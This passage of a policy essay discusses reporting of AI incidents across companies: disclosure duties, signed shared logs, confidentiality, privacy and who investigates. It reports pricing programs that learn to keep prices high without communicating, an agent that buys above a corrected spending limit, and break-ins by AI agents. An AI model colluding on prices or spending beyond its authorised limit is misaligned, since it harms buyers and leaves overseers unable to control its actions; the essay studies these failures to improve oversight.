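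The US has no general federal duty to disclose dangerous behaviour by AI (Merken and Scarcella, 2026, *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*). After the visa applications came to light, a White House task force said developers must disclose incidents immediately and began designing a process for this. The federal guidance that followed is voluntary.

All these duties fall on companies. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) describes systems that would also take reports from users, victims and anyone else who knows of an incident. These reports would help reveal failures that a provider has overlooked or doesn't want to disclose, but not those that victims can't see.

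### When no company has the whole record

Failures between systems are the hardest to report because each company may see only its own part, and that part may look normal. The two booksellers' pricing programs, for example, each worked as their owners had set them up to. The EU's definition of a serious incident can cover such cases because it includes harm that a system indirectly leads to, but a provider has to connect the harm with its own system before it can report anything.

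*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* gives an example in which a company's agent negotiates for several days to buy servers from a supplier's agent. The company sets the agent's spending limit at $20,000 by mistake, then corrects it to $10,000 during the negotiation. The agent has checked its limit only at the start, so it agrees to a price above the new one. The supplier's log shows an ordinary sale, and the company's log of the negotiation shows an agent with permission to spend $20,000. To find the cause, an investigator needs to know when the agent last checked its limit, when the limit changed and when the sale took place.

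The proposed remedy gives each agent an identity that can be traced to a responsible person or organisation. Each company signs the record of what its own agents did, adding a cryptographic mark that only it can make but anyone can verify. A shared log that nobody can alter unnoticed then joins these records. The signature prevents a company from changing its account later without being noticed, though it doesn't prove that the recorded action took place. The companies should also agree in advance how they will investigate problems together.

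Even a complete log of messages would not be enough in every case, because pricing programs can learn to keep prices high without communicating. Detecting this requires comparing prices across the whole market, which the marketplace is best placed to do. Investigators can reconstruct such events when they have access to many firms' trading records, as they did after the Flash Crash, though it took the two regulators more than four months.

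The simplest objection to logging is its cost. Every participant pays for it every day, but the benefit comes only after something goes wrong and may go to someone else. Recording only the steps that cross a company boundary, such as offers, approvals and payments, would cost less but lose some of the evidence about why an agent acted.

Confidentiality is a more serious problem. A log that both sides could read would show a seller how much the buyer was willing to pay. A log shared among competitors could also make it easier for them to collude on prices. Companies also fear lawsuits. *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* (McGregor, 2026) argues that a frank written account of what went wrong is what a plaintiff's lawyer would want, so the companies that understand failures best are the most reluctant to document them.

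A reasonable compromise is for each company to keep its own records and open them only to an independent investigator after an incident. Keeping everything in those records out of court would go too far, since victims may have no other evidence. In the Workday case, legal privilege already keeps the company's bias tests from the people suing it. Careful companies could also benefit from sharing. McGregor told Bloomberg Government that without good government statistics, people will blame the most responsible company for harm done by the least responsible one (*Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support*).

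Privacy is easier to protect, at least partly. Agents can work with placeholders such as "customer 17" while separate software holds the real names, so shared records don't have to contain them. But a rare combination of dates, places and purchases can still identify someone, and a company can't take information back once another company has it.

Someone must also have the power to investigate incidents. The EU's rules do not require an independent inquiry after an incident, and GovAI found that voluntary investigations of recent break-ins, including the one at Hugging Face, produced useful lessons but left important questions unanswered. In 2024, CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, proposed a common US reporting framework that drew on other industries. McGregor recommends that governments begin with security incidents, because companies and agencies already have routines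 for sharing information about them. That is probably the quickest way to start, but it would reveal break-ins by AI agents long before it revealed hiring programs that mark people down or pricing programs that have stopped competing with each other.
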